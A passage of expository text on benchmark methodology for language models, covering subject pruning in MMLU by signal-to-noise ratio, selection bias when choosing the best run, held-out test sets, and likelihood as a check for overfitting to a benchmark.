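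Evaluators can also shorten a benchmark without making it less reliable. Heineman and colleagues ranked the subjects in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by signal-to-noise ratio. The top 16 subjects together had a higher ratio than the full test, and using only them raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. Some of the discarded subjects had faulty questions. Of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, ten were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. However, a developer who cares about a discarded subject still has to test it.

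A harder objection is that developers who lead with a task score will fit their models to the benchmark, whose gold standard is only a proxy for usefulness. Suppose 100 runs are equally good and each one's development-set score has a standard error of one point. The highest-scoring run will look about 2.5 points better than it is. Researchers must therefore compute the final score on examples they didn't use to choose the run, and they must not test on those examples repeatedly. Shi and colleagues ran their follow-up analyses on a separate section of the *Wall Street Journal* corpus to avoid tuning on the standard test set.

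Selecting by likelihood instead wouldn't solve this. Held-out text is plentiful, so luck matters less, but likelihood selects for a different goal. It also stops being a neutral measure once decisions depend on it, as the debate over loss-based limits shows. Using several tasks protects better, provided the report gives each result separately. Sagawa and Kojima computed the correlation between loss and performance for each of their 36 chemistry tasks and found that it varied with the task and with the resource they increased, which an average over tasks would have hidden.

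Likelihood can also help detect overfitting to a benchmark. If a change raises the benchmark score but makes held-out text much less probable, the model may have learned the benchmark's quirks. It may instead have improved at the task, as Smith's parsers did under contrastive estimation, so the evaluator should test it on newly labelled examples before deciding.
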